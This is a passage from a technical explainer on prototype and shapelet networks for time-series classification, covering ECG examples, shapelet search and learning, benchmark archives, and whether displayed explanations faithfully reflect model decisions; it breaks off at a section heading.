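# Prototype and shapelet networks for time-series classification

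## Time-series classification and explanation by example

Prototype and shapelet networks are machine-learning models that classify a time series, a sequence of measurements ordered in time, by comparing it with a small set of learned patterns. A shapelet is a short pattern, and the model measures how closely the best-matching stretch of the series resembles it. "Prototype" is a broader term for any learned reference that a network compares with its input. The comparison also explains the prediction, because the user can see which pattern matched and, in many designs, which part of the series matched it.

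In *ProtoECGNet*, Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a network on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 electrocardiograms (ECGs), each a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity from twelve leads. For one test recording, the network predicts an anteroseptal myocardial infarction, a heart attack in the front wall of the heart and the wall between its lower chambers. To explain the prediction, it highlights seconds 5 to 5.9 of the recording and shows them beside seconds 8.9 to 9.8 of a training recording, with a similarity score of 9.09. Sethi and colleagues think the match is based on the ST segment, the part of the trace just after the main spike of each beat. This segment is unusually high in the leads over the front of the chest, which is a recognised sign of infarction.

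The central question for this family of models is whether the network's output depended on those 0.9 seconds. The figure doesn't establish that it did, though a cardiologist might well find it convincing. The network slides the prototype along the whole recording and averages the five best matches, but the figure highlights only one region. The network also compares numerical features rather than voltages, and those features can depend on signal outside the highlighted interval. A final classifier then combines this prototype's score with the scores of other prototypes to produce a diagnosis.

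### Series, distances and features

A univariate series has one channel, such as a single temperature sensor, and a multivariate series has several parallel channels. The twelve leads of an ECG are twelve channels; at 100 measurements a second, ten seconds of recording make a table of 12 by 1,000 numbers. A subsequence, or segment, is a contiguous stretch of a series. In the series (3, 1, 4, 6, 2), the values (1, 4, 6) form a subsequence, but (3, 4, 2) do not, because they skip points. *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023) uses a sliding-window definition, under which a series of 1,000 points contains 907 subsequences of 94 points, roughly the length of the highlighted ECG stretch. Even a short pattern therefore has many places to match. The methods require only a sequence, not necessarily one ordered in time, so researchers routinely treat the outline of a leaf or a chemical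 spectrum as a "time series".

The simplest way to compare two series of equal length is the Euclidean distance. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes it as pairing the *i*-th value of one series with the *i*-th value of the other. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For (0, 3, 1) and (0, 0, 5), the differences are 0, 3 and −4, and the distance is 5. The distance between a spike, (0, 5, 0, 0), and the same spike one step later, (0, 0, 5, 0), is about 7.1, while the distance from the first spike to a flat line of zeros is only 5. Because this strict pairing can make a slightly late copy of a pattern less similar to the original than a flat line is, many methods slide the pattern along the series or allow the time axis to stretch.

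Neural networks usually compare inputs in a latent space, the space of numerical features that a part of the network called the encoder computes from the input. In the branch of ProtoECGNet that handles local wave shapes, the encoder turns the table of 12 by 1,000 voltages into 32 time steps with 512 features each, and the network measures similarity between those features. Two curves that look alike may lie far apart in latent space, and the reverse can also happen.

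Most of these encoders consist of convolutions. A convolution slides a short list of weights, the kernel, along the series. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the corresponding value and adds the products. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) applied to the series (2, 2, 5, 5, 5) gives 3, 3 and 0, so it responds to a rise over two steps. Adding 10 to every value would leave those outputs unchanged because the weights sum to zero. Such a feature therefore does not encode the signal's absolute level, which a person can see immediately on a plot.

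The receptive field of a feature is the stretch of input that can affect it. For the kernel above, this stretch is three points long. If a second kernel of the same width runs over the outputs of the first, each of its outputs depends on five points of the original series. Dilation, which spaces the entries of a kernel apart, widens the field without adding weights. Deep encoders stack many such layers, so one latent time step can depend on far more of the recording than the short interval shown for it in a figure.

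### Plausible and faithful explanations

An ordinary deep network outputs a label without explaining it. One way to explain the label is to compute an explanation afterwards ("post hoc"), such as a saliency map that colours each point of an ECG by its estimated importance to the prediction. Another is to build the explanation into the model, so that the prediction depends on it. Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *ProtoTSNet*, call this second approach "ante hoc" and include most prototype networks in it. The exceptions are methods that extract prototypes from a network that has already been trained.

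Researchers in this field often assume that a built-in explanation is faithful. Sethi and colleagues describe theirs as "faithful by design". In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) argue that the explanation is inherently faithful because the user sees the same objects that support the prediction. This is partly right, because the similarity scores do enter the calculation, whereas a post hoc saliency map doesn't guarantee that what it shows was used in the prediction. But the calculation uses a latent vector, and the user sees a plot of the raw signal from which the encoder computed that vector. The argument holds only if the two are interchangeable, which is an empirical question.

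The terms for this gap come from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish between the criteria an explanation might satisfy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises their distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. It also cites a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues. If a method produces the same explanation after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers, the explanation cannot be about the model, however sensible it looks.

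In the human evaluation of ProtoECGNet, a cardiologist and an internist rated every stored prototype from 1 to 5 on how well it represented its diagnosis and how clear it was. The cardiologist's ratings averaged 4.29 for representativeness and 4.48 for clarity, and the internist's averaged 3.59 and 4.73. Neither physician saw a test recording or a prediction, so the ratings measure whether the prototypes are plausible textbook examples but don't show what drove any particular output.

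Nor can one assume that the two properties rise together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments with classifiers that had a planted shortcut available, a cue that predicts the label without being the intended evidence. Some training methods improved the plausibility of explanations more consistently than their faithfulness, and another made the classifier more robust to changes in the shortcut while its faithfulness score fell. (In work on counterfactual explanations of time series the word has a different sense: in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026), a "plausible" explanation is an altered series that still looks like a realistic signal.)

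Measuring faithfulness is harder than collecting ratings because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. Jacovi and Goldberg argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. So for the ECG above, the sensible question is how much the output depended on the highlighted stretch and how much on everything else.

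### Four things called a prototype

The answer depends a good deal on what kind of object the prototype is. Małkus and colleagues note that some studies use "prototype" to mean a full-length series and others a subsequence. Prototypes fall into four cases, depending on what the model compares and what the user sees.

A prototype can be a free-form curve, as in a learned shapelet. Shapelets were originally subsequences cut from training series, and Pasos Ruiz, Flynn and Bagnall (2020), in *Benchmarking Multivariate Time Series Classification Algorithms*, name interpretability as one of the biggest attractions of shapelets. Training adjusts the values of a learned shapelet freely, so the resulting curve need not occur in any recording. The model compares the curve with each stretch of the raw series and keeps the smallest distance. The user sees the curve, perhaps laid over the closest-matching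 stretch.

A prototype can also be a latent point that represents a whole series. *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues, 2019) uses ten such prototypes to classify 15-second ECG segments from preterm infants by how far the heart had slowed. The network compares the latent vector of the entire segment with each prototype. Users can't view a latent point directly, so they see either the nearest training example or a signal produced by a decoder, a second network that turns latent vectors back into signals. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) introduces ProSeNet, which also uses whole-series prototypes, in this case for single heartbeats. After prototypes with small weights were removed, 23 remained. The paper proposes showing the prototypes most similar to a heartbeat beside its automatic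 label.

TapNet, which Pasos Ruiz and colleagues included in their comparison, uses a more abstract kind of prototype. It represents each class by one point in latent space, a weighted average of that class's training series, and classifies a new series by its Euclidean distance from each point. A plot of these points shows which series fall near which class, but it gives the user no curve to inspect and does not show what in the signal put the series there. Song and colleagues likewise observe that latent class centres in general organize the latent space but do not serve as explanations for a user.

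The remaining kind of prototype, used in the infarction example, is a real segment of a training series. Małkus and colleagues define such a prototypical part as a contiguous stretch of time across all channels, with a counterpart in latent space. During training, the prototype is a free latent vector. A step called projection then replaces it with the latent vector of the nearest training segment, so that it corresponds to a specific part of a real recording. The network compares latent vectors, but the user sees two pieces of raw signal. Because the stored piece is real, it will tend to look right to an expert, but that doesn't show which of its properties produced the match, or whether those properties lie inside the piece at all.

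The free-form curve is the only kind that is displayed in the same form in which it is compared. Every other kind must be translated from features back to a signal, and that translation can produce an explanation that is plausible but not faithful to the model.

### The origin in image recognition

The segment-based designs derive from ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tested on photographs of 200 bird species in *This Looks Like That*. Its encoder divides an image into a 7-by-7 grid of latent patches, and the network finds the patch most similar to each of its prototypes, ten per species. One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The network uses a weighted sum of these scores to choose the species. Projection ties every prototype to a patch of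 a training photograph, so the explanation can take the form "this part of the image looks like that part of a known example". Chen and colleagues dropped the decoder that earlier prototype networks had used to draw their prototypes, because it failed to produce realistic natural images. For time series, segments replace the patches, and the rest of the idea carries over with few changes.

### The UCR and UEA archives

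Nearly all the accuracy figures in this field come from two public collections. Eamonn Keogh's group at the University of California, Riverside, released one of them, the UCR archive of univariate datasets, in 2002 with 16 sets, and it has held 128 since 2018. Series lengths vary widely. *TimePoint* (2025) lists the heartbeat sets ECG200 and ECG5000 at 96 and 140 points per series, and CinCECGTorso at 1,639. Many of the older sets are already z-normalised, meaning that the curators subtracted the mean of each series and divided by its standard deviation. Dau and colleagues defend this with the example of GunPoint, a set of hand movements filmed on camera, where a classifier that used absolute height would fail if someone zoomed the lens. Because of this normalisation, explanations on these sets cannot refer to the original amplitude of the signal.

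The University of East Anglia followed in 2018 with the UEA archive of 30 multivariate datasets. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) enlarged it to 133 problems, or 147 datasets with preprocessed variants, and renamed it Multiverse. Its series range from 8 points (pen strokes) to 17,984 (the movements of roundworms), and from 2 channels to 1,345. Much of the earlier work, including the evaluation of ProtoTSNet, used the original 30 datasets, some of which are tiny. AtrialFibrillation, a set of ECGs in three classes, has 15 training and 15 test series, so each test series accounts for almost seven percentage points of accuracy. Six published classifiers score between 13 and 40 per cent on it.

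There are reasons for caution besides size. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 UCR datasets to their sources and found only 38 that pose a real prediction problem on data sampled over time. In 41 sets, the test data are not independent of the training data. ShapeletSim is an artificial set in which each series contains one of two shapes hidden in noise, which guarantees that shapelet methods can separate the classes. The paper also cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who applied the same shuffle to the time points of every series and found that accuracy barely changed on about a third of the 112 equal-length sets. Shuffling destroys every local shape, so a high score on those sets is not evidence that a network recognised the shape it displays.

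The medical datasets need particular care because a pattern can look diagnostic even when the classes are not diagnoses. In CinCECGTorso, the task is to identify which of four people produced an ECG. In ECGFiveDays, all the ECGs come from one person, and the label is which of two dates each was recorded on. An abnormal-looking beat given as an explanation for an ECGFiveDays classification would therefore be evidence of the recording date.

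## How shapelets are searched for and learned

*Time Series Shapelets* (Ye and Keogh, 2009) introduced the original shapelets, which are cut from training series. Its opening example uses the leaves of the stinging nettle and *Verbena urticifolia*, the "false nettle", which people often confuse. Colour and size vary too much within each species to help, and insects have bitten pieces out of some leaves. Ye and Keogh turned each leaf's outline into a one-dimensional series. Comparing whole outlines did not do significantly better than guessing, but one short piece, where the stem joins the leaf, separated the species. The angle there is almost 90 degrees in the nettle and much shallower in the false nettle.

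### Trying every subsequence

The original algorithm for finding shapelets treats every subsequence of every training series within a chosen range of lengths as a candidate. It slides each candidate along each training series and keeps the smallest Euclidean distance, which reduces the series to a single number. It then sorts the series by this number and looks for the threshold that best separates the classes.

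"Best" here means the highest information gain, which is the drop in entropy from the split. Entropy measures how mixed a group is, and it is zero when all members belong to one class. Ye and Keogh illustrate it with six series of class A and four of class B, which have an entropy of 0.673 (using natural logarithms). If a threshold puts five of the As on the near side and leaves one A with the four Bs on the far side, the weighted average entropy falls to 0.250, so the gain is 0.423. The algorithm tries a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring distances and keeps the candidate and threshold with the highest gain. It can then repeat the search within each group, which produces a decision tree with one shapelet at every fork.

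For the leaves, the tree has a single fork. If any stretch of the outline lies within 5.1 of the shapelet, the leaf is a false nettle, and otherwise it is a stinging nettle. When the answer is "false nettle", this is about as complete an explanation as the field has to offer. The label depends on one distance, and the user can see both of the curves that produced it. Changing the rest of the outline can't undo the match. (This holds only if nobody z-normalises the series as a whole, because then every point affects the mean and standard deviation, and through them every window.)

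The answer "stinging nettle" is harder to illustrate because the tree gives it when no part of the outline closely matches the shapelet, which leaves no particular segment to highlight. The same is true of the gun class in GunPoint, the set of filmed hand movements. The shapelet found there is a small dip that appears when the actor lowers an empty hand, overshoots and corrects. With a gun, she feels for the holster and the dip is missing, so the tree identifies the gun by the dip's absence. The tree classified 93.3 per cent of the test recordings correctly, against 91.3 per cent for a nearest-neighbour classifier with Euclidean distance, a difference of three recordings out of 150.

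A brute-force search is very slow. With *n* training series of length *T*, there are on the order of *nT*² candidates. Comparing a candidate with one series involves up to *T* windows of up to *T* points each, so comparing it with all *n* series takes on the order of *nT*² operations. The whole search therefore takes O(*n*²*T*⁴) time. Doubling the number of series quadruples the time, and doubling their length multiplies it by sixteen. (Ye and Keogh count each comparison of two windows as one step, so their formula is cubic in the length.) The UCR dataset Trace, with 200 series of 275 points, has 7,480,200 candidates, and Ye and Keogh estimated that a brute-force search would take about three days.

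Ye and Keogh found two shortcuts that speed up the search without changing its result. The program stops adding up a distance once the running total exceeds the smallest distance found so far. It also abandons a candidate partway through the training set if even the most favorable arrangement of the remaining series could not beat the highest gain so far. On a set of synthetic lightning signals, brute force needed about five days for 160 series, and the two shortcuts together made the search roughly a thousand times faster. *Ultra-Fast Shapelets for Time Series Classification* (Wistuba, Grabocka and Schmidt-Thieme, 2015) used random subsequences instead of searching for the best ones, and matched the prediction quality of existing methods.

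### The shapelet transform

A decision tree has to repeat the shapelet search at every fork, and trees are prone to overfitting. *A Shapelet Transform for Time Series Classification* (Lines, Davis and colleagues, 2012) therefore separated shapelet discovery from classification. Its algorithm scans the training data once and scores every candidate with an F-statistic, which compares the differences between the classes' average distances to the candidate with the spread inside each class. Unlike a single threshold, the F-statistic extends naturally to three or more classes. The algorithm discards candidates that overlap a better one from the same series and keeps the *k* best overall. Each series is then represented by its distances to these *k* shapelets, which any standard classifier can take as input.

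Lines and colleagues also normalised every window before comparing it, a step the original papers do not mention. Middlehurst and colleagues now include z-normalisation in the definition of the shapelet distance.

The transform can improve accuracy, and Lines and colleagues argue that it retains the explanatory power of shapelets. The features do remain interpretable, since each is still the distance to a visible piece of a real series, but whether the decision is interpretable depends on the classifier. In a tree, each shapelet has a distance threshold that determines which branch a series follows. A support vector machine or a random forest may combine a hundred distances in ways that nobody can read off a plot, so a user can look at one of the shapelets and still not know how its distance affected the prediction.

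### Learning shapelets by gradient descent

*Learning Time-Series Shapelets* (Grabocka, Schilling and colleagues, 2014) introduced learned shapelets, whose values are trained together with the classifier's weights. This avoids enumerating candidates and lets the shapelets adapt to one another, whereas the search scores each candidate separately.

Gradient descent needs a differentiable path from the classification error back to each point of the shapelet. Lipiński, in *Time Series Classification with Shapelets*, derives it for two classes. Take a shapelet *s* with *L* points and a series *x*. The distance to the window that starts at position *j* is the mean squared difference:

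Dⱼ = (1/L) Σₗ (xⱼ₊ₗ₋₁ − sₗ)²

The shapelet feature should be the smallest of these distances. Since the minimum is not differentiable everywhere, the method replaces it with a soft minimum, a weighted average in which small distances get most of the weight:

M = Σⱼ Dⱼ e^(αDⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(αDⱼ)

The parameter α is negative. The further it lies below zero, the closer M comes to the true minimum. With several shapelets, each has its own soft minimum Mₖ, and a linear classifier adds them up:

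ŷ = w₀ + Σₖ wₖMₖ

The logistic function σ turns this score into a probability, σ(ŷ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ŷ)). For a series with label y, which is 0 or 1, the loss is −y log σ(ŷ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(ŷ)), plus a penalty on large weights.

The gradient for one point of the shapelet follows from the chain rule, with *w* the weight of that shapelet:

∂loss/∂sₗ = (σ(ŷ) − y) · w · Σⱼ gⱼ · (2/L)(sₗ − xⱼ₊ₗ₋₁)

where gⱼ = e^(αDⱼ)(1 + α(Dⱼ − M)) / Σᵢ e^(αDᵢ)

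Here σ(ŷ) − y is the prediction error, and *w* determines whether a smaller distance raises or lowers the score. The factor gⱼ is the sensitivity of the soft minimum to window *j*, and the last term is proportional to the gap between the shapelet's point and the corresponding point in the window.

A small example shows what this does. Let the shapelet be (0, 2, 0) and the series (0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0). There are four windows:

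| Window | Mean squared distance | Weight at α = −10 | Weight at α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1.667 | under 0.001 | 0.162 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 1.667 | under 0.001 | 0.162 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 0.333 | over 0.999 | 0.616 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2.667 | under 0.001 | 0.060 |

At α = −10 the soft minimum is 0.333, the same as the true minimum to three decimals. At α = −1 it is 0.905, almost three times as large, because 38 per cent of the weight is on the other three windows. The usual picture shows the shapelet over (1, 2, 0) only, so it leaves out a good part of the calculation for the model with α = −1.

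The weak soft minimum can also make the shapelet look closer to the series when a window matches worse, which a person reading M as "how well the pattern fits somewhere" would not expect. At α = −1, the sensitivity gⱼ for the last window is −0.045, and M would fall from 0.905 to 0.794 if that window became arbitrarily distant.

With α = −10, w₀ = 1 and w = −2, a close match raises the probability of class 1. Before the training step, the score is 0.333 and the probability of class 1 is 0.583. If the series belongs to class 1, the gradient is −0.557 for the shapelet's first point and nearly zero for the other two. One step of size 0.1 then moves the first point from 0 to 0.056, towards the value 1 in the matching window. If the series belongs to class 0, the step moves that point to −0.078, away from the window. The loss has no separate term for resemblance to the data, so a learned shapelet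 can end up unlike any stretch of it, a failure that *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization* (2019) documents.

*The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (2016) describes the full algorithm as taking its starting shapelets from k-means clustering of training segments and using a logistic model for each class. Grabocka and colleagues compared the method with 13 baselines on 28 datasets and found a statistically significant improvement in wins and ranks.

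The practical effect of the soft minimum depends on α. The Python library pyts sets α to −100 by default, which is sharp enough for the example above, but the effect of a given α depends on the scale of the data. Multiplying all the values of the series and the shapelet by 10 multiplies the squared distances by 100, so α = −1 on the new scale acts like α = −100 on the old one. It is safer to compute both the soft and the true minimum for the series in question, and check that they agree, before trusting the overlay.

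The soft minimum may not be necessary. *Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series* (2020) argues that the ordinary minimum is enough, because it is differentiable almost everywhere, except at ties between windows. *Channel masking for multivariate time series shapelets* (2017) uses the ordinary minimum, so its gradient passes only through the best-matching window. The window shown to the user is therefore the only one whose distance enters the score.

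### Shapelets as convolutions

A shapelet sliding along a series looks much like a convolution kernel, and the algebra bears this out. Expanding the squared distance between a shapelet *s* and a window *x* gives

‖x − s‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖s‖² − 2 s·x

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared values of *x*. The last term contains the dot product s·x, which is exactly what a convolution layer computes at each position. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Kernels Can Be the Best Shapelets*, turn this into a theorem. Taking the smallest squared distance over all windows is the same as computing the dot products, subtracting half of ‖x‖² + ‖s‖² from each, taking the maximum ("max pooling") and multiplying by −2. In the example, the third window has a dot product of 4, and the squared norms are 5 and 4. That gives 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and multiplying by −2 gives 1, the squared distance before dividing by three.

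Without the norm term, the layer can select different windows. For example, the shapelet (0, 2, 0) has a dot product of 4 with an exact copy of itself and 10 with the flat stretch (5, 5, 5). An ordinary convolution with max pooling would therefore select the flat stretch, although its squared distance from the shapelet is 59 and the copy's is 0. Only the window's norm can cause this difference in ranking, because the shapelet's norm is the same for every window. If all windows have the same norm, as they do after z-normalisation (except flat ones), dot product and distance rank them identically. Otherwise, a large value is enough to produce a strong response in an ordinary convolutional network, so plotting its kernel and calling it "the pattern the network looks for" can be quite misleading.

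Qu and colleagues built ShapeConv on the theorem. The model keeps the norm term, so its convolution layer computes true shapelet distances and its kernels can serve as shapelets. For each class, the initialisation cuts the training series into several parts along the time axis and averages the subsequences within each part, so each kernel starts from a specific class and region. Two penalties during training keep the kernels close to the data and different from one another.

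On the UCR dataset Herring, ShapeConv trained in about nine seconds, while the earlier method, Learning Time-Series Shapelets, took 1 to 3.5 hours, depending on shapelet length. ShapeConv's best accuracy was 75.0 per cent, compared with 64.1 per cent for the earlier method. Qu and colleagues attribute this difference to optimisation, because the earlier method did not improve with longer shapelets.

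ShapeConv's next step is less transparent. It passes the distances to a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network that can combine them non-linearly, so a given shapelet may count for a class in one series and against it in another, depending on the other distances. The kernels are readable, but no fixed weight gives a shapelet's role in the decision. Qu and colleagues found no significant difference in performance when they replaced the perceptron with a support vector machine, so either could be used. Other designs change how shapelets are matched. For example, the dilated shapelets in *Convolutional Shapelet Transform* (Guillaume, Vrain and Elloumi, 2021) leave gaps between their points.

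### A linear model with an opaque fallback

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on Time Series Classification Using Interpretability Gated Networks*, went back to a linear classifier. Their Shapelet Bottleneck Model learns separate shapelets for each channel, at six lengths from 5 to 80 per cent of the series. It converts each shapelet's distances into a predicate, a number between 0 and 1 for how far the statement "this series contains this shapelet" holds:

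p = maxⱼ e^(−(ε·dⱼ)²)

Here dⱼ is the Euclidean distance to window *j*, and ε sets how quickly the predicate falls as the match gets worse. An exact match gives 1. With ε = 1, the best window in the worked example has a distance of 1 and gives 0.37, while the worst gives 0.0003. The model uses a hard maximum when it makes a prediction. Training can use the gradient of a soft maximum, so windows that aren't displayed may influence the learned shapelets, but they don't enter the final score.

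Each class's score is a weighted sum of the predicates, so a user can rank the shapelets by weight times predicate to see the main reasons for a prediction. A penalty on the weights pushes many of them towards zero, which shortens the list. For the heartbeats in ECG200, the learned rules are that a normal beat should contain a certain rising shapelet and lack a certain falling one. Wen and colleagues note that the most important shapelet for a class may not look like anything in that class, and that the real reason for the prediction is then that the series lacks the other classes' shapelets.

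The maximum also discards information. A predicate does not record how often a pattern occurs or when. To make up for this, Wen and colleagues combined the shapelet model with a deep network that receives the whole series, and called the combination InterpGN. A gate decides how much each part contributes. It takes the class probabilities r₁, …, r_C that the shapelet model assigns to the *C* classes and computes

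η = (C · Σ rᵢ² − 1) / (C − 1)

The weight η is 1 when the shapelet model puts all its probability on one class and 0 when it spreads it evenly. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give η = 0.64, while 0.6 and 0.4 give only 0.04. The combined output is η times the shapelet model's scores plus (1 − η) times the network's scores. At prediction time, the user can set a threshold for η above which the combined model uses only the shapelet model's scores. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, this happens when the shapelet model gives one class a probability above about 0.85. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 reduced accuracy by only 0.35 percentage points on average.

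For inputs above the threshold, the shapelets fully explain the prediction, since nothing else contributes to it. Below the threshold, they explain the shapelet model's low confidence and its share of the sum, but not the network's share. That share isn't simply 1 − η, because the gate mixes raw scores and nothing fixes the scale of the network's scores. Suppose the shapelet model gives class A a probability of 0.9, which is a lead of about 2.2 in raw score, and the network gives class B a lead of 5. With η = 0.64, the mixture gives A a lead of 0.64 × 2.2 ≈ 1.4 and B a lead of 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, so the output is B, even though a display of the matched shapelets would show good evidence for A.

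In the extreme case, an input matches none of the shapelets. All predicates are then close to 0, all classes get nearly the same score, η is close to 0, and the prediction comes almost entirely from the opaque network. Wen and colleagues found, on one dataset they plotted, that inputs with low η mostly lie on the boundaries between classes. These are the difficult cases, where a user would probably most want an explanation. The gate also doesn't help when the shapelet model is confident but wrong, because η is then high and the network has little influence on the prediction.

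On the 30 original UEA datasets, the shapelet model alone averaged 72.6 per cent accuracy, the deep network alone 74.6 and the combination, InterpGN, 76.0. On intensive-care records, where the task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours, InterpGN raised accuracy from the shapelet model's 65.8 per cent to 70.3. However, recall, the share of deaths identified, fell from 65.7 per cent to 56.9, below the deep network's 63.4.

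### How accurate shapelet methods are

Lee, Lee and Lee (2026), in *INSHAPE*, retrained the main shapelet methods on all 128 UCR and the 30 original UEA datasets. These included, besides the models above, ShapeNet, which embeds candidate segments of different lengths in one latent space; SVP-T, a transformer that takes shapes as its input; and SoftShape, which weights segments by their contribution to the classification. They left the full InterpGN out of the main comparison because its network uses the entire series, and reported its result separately. They treated SoftShape similarly, with a restricted version that uses only the selected segments.

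| Method | UCR, mean accuracy (%) | UEA, mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Time-Series Shapelets | 62.62 | 71.50 |
| SVP-T | 70.18 | 67.83 |
| ShapeNet | 72.13 | 63.06 |
| Shapelet Bottleneck Model | 73.75 | 72.77 |
| ShapeConv | 74.79 | 66.55 |
| SoftShape, restricted | 78.20 | not given |
| InterpGN, full | 79.88 | not given |
| SoftShape, full | 84.00 | not given |
| INSHAPE | 84.05 | 74.29 |

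INSHAPE clearly led the restricted models on the univariate datasets. On the multivariate datasets, it beat or tied the Shapelet Bottleneck Model on 16 and lost on 14.

These averages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Qu and colleagues reported 85.1 per cent for ShapeConv on 125 UCR sets, ten points more than in the table and slightly more than the 84.2 per cent they list for ROCKET, a strong method that uses random convolution kernels and offers no shapelets. Lee and colleagues split the UCR data differently, which may account for some of the gap. But they used the standard split for the UEA sets, and ShapeConv still fell from 75.0 to 66.55 per cent, while the Shapelet Bottleneck Model scored almost exactly what Wen and colleagues had reported. Qu and colleagues call average accuracy over such varied datasets "meaningless to some extent". Learned shapelets do seem able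 to come close to strong opaque models, but these results don't establish that any one design leads by two or three points. The table includes only shapelet methods, so it doesn't settle how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

INSHAPE also uses the term "shapelet" loosely, since it has no library of patterns to compare an input with. A change-point algorithm cuts the input into segments, a selector network keeps some of them and sets the rest to zero, and a deep convolutional network classifies what remains. On the UCR datasets it keeps 2.4 segments on average, covering about half the series. The user can see which segments the classifier received, but not which of their properties affected the classification. Lee and colleagues also tested a version closer to the usual shapelet approach, replacing each kept segment with the nearest of a set of shared patterns. Accuracy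 on 18 datasets fell from 86.8 to 81.5 per cent.

Part of INSHAPE's advantage comes from keeping the position of each segment. Lee and colleagues constructed series with one upward and one downward peak, where the class depends only on which comes first. In another set, the class depends on whether the peaks are 20 or 50 steps apart. With shapelets as long as one peak, the four methods that rely on shapelet distances scored between 50 and 55 per cent, about chance for two classes. This is because "up, then down" and "down, then up" contain the same two patterns and so have the same minimum distances. Longer shapelets that span both peaks can solve the task perfectly, but the explanation is then one long curve that doesn't single out the peaks or their order.

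Lee and colleagues also tested how well models predict using only their most important shapelets, ranked by the size of their weights. With the top three, the Shapelet Bottleneck Model fell from 73.75 to 42.17 per cent on the UCR sets, and Learning Time-Series Shapelets fell from 62.62 to 40.25. The test is harsh because three shapelets can hardly distinguish dozens of classes, and the ranking is the same for every input, regardless of which shapelets match it. Even so, figures explaining these models usually show only two or three shapelets. The full set, with each shapelet placed where it best matches a series, covers about 98 per cent of that series.

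## Why learned shapelets may not resemble the data, and how they are constrained

A shapelet found by search is cut from a training series, so it resembles the data. A learned shapelet may not, because the loss that trains it contains only the classification error and a penalty on large weights. Training can therefore produce a curve that looks unlike any of the series, as long as its distances to them differ between classes.

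Suppose every series is flat at zero except for a peak one point wide, with height 1 in class A and height 2 in class B, and that the shapelet is a single point at height 10. In both classes the closest point to the shapelet is the peak, so the smallest squared distance is (10 − 1)² = 81 for A and (10 − 2)² = 64 for B. Any threshold between 64 and 81 classifies every series correctly, although no series rises above 2.

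The loss can even favour the unrealistic shapelet. For a shapelet at height *h* (from 2 upwards), the two squared distances differ by 2*h* − 3, which is 1 at height 2 and 17 at height 10. To produce the same difference in score with the shapelet at height 2 as with the one at height 10, the classifier needs a weight 17 times as large, which increases the penalty on weights.

According to *Shapelets*, a guide to the Python library tslearn, a shapelet separates two classes if most series of one class contain it and series of the other don't. A series counts as containing a shapelet if the distance between them is small. In the example, neither class contains the shapelet. An overlay would still mark the right place, since the classes differ at the peak, but the feature actually measures the peak's height, which a point drawn at height 10 doesn't show.

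Learned shapelets can drift away from the data even when they start close to it. In *Adversarial Dynamic Shapelet Networks*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) trained Learning Time-Series Shapelets on a set of power-demand curves, starting from k-means clusters of real segments. When they plotted the learned shapelet closest to a given series, it no longer resembled any part of that series. This is only one dataset, but such drift is to be expected if no term in the loss keeps the shapelets close to real segments.

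### Large distances as evidence

A linear classifier can give a distance a positive weight for some class, so that the class's score rises as the series gets farther from the shapelet. If the shapelet is realistic, this is a rule about absence, like the one for the stinging nettle. But a raw distance keeps growing after the shapelet is clearly missing. With a weight of 0.5, a distance of 4 adds 2 to the score and a distance of 40 adds 20, though a person would call the shapelet equally absent in both cases. In the peaks example, the evidence for class A is that its series are slightly farther than those of class B from a point that neither class contains.

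The Shapelet Bottleneck Model removes much of this incentive with a predicate that turns a distance *d* into a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, the shapelet at height 10 gives e⁻⁸¹ for class A and e⁻⁶⁴ for class B. Both are effectively zero, so this shapelet can no longer separate the classes. A shapelet at height 2 can separate them, because it gives 0.37 for class A and 1 for class B.

Wen and colleagues compared the Gaussian predicate with a more common one, a sigmoid of *c* − *d* with a learned threshold *c*. With the sigmoid, a shapelet far from the data can still produce a usable difference. For example, when *c* = 8.5, the shapelet at height 10 gives 0.38 and 0.62. In their experiments, the Gaussian predicate was more accurate, its classifier weights were sparser and its shapelets were closer to the data. They measured closeness by the average distance between the shapelets and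 the test series that the model classified correctly, weighting each shapelet by its importance to the class.

Their results also suggest that forcing shapelets too close to the data reduces accuracy. A larger ε makes the predicate fall off faster, which forces shapelets closer to the data, but accuracy dropped significantly from ε = 5 upwards. Wen and colleagues settled on ε = 1. Their measure of closeness also leaves out shapelets with negative weights, so it doesn't show how closely the curves that count against a class resemble the data. These curves can be important. In a set of accelerometer recordings of eight gestures, the model can recognise the "angle" gesture by the absence of the other gestures' shapelets.

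### Adversarial regularisation

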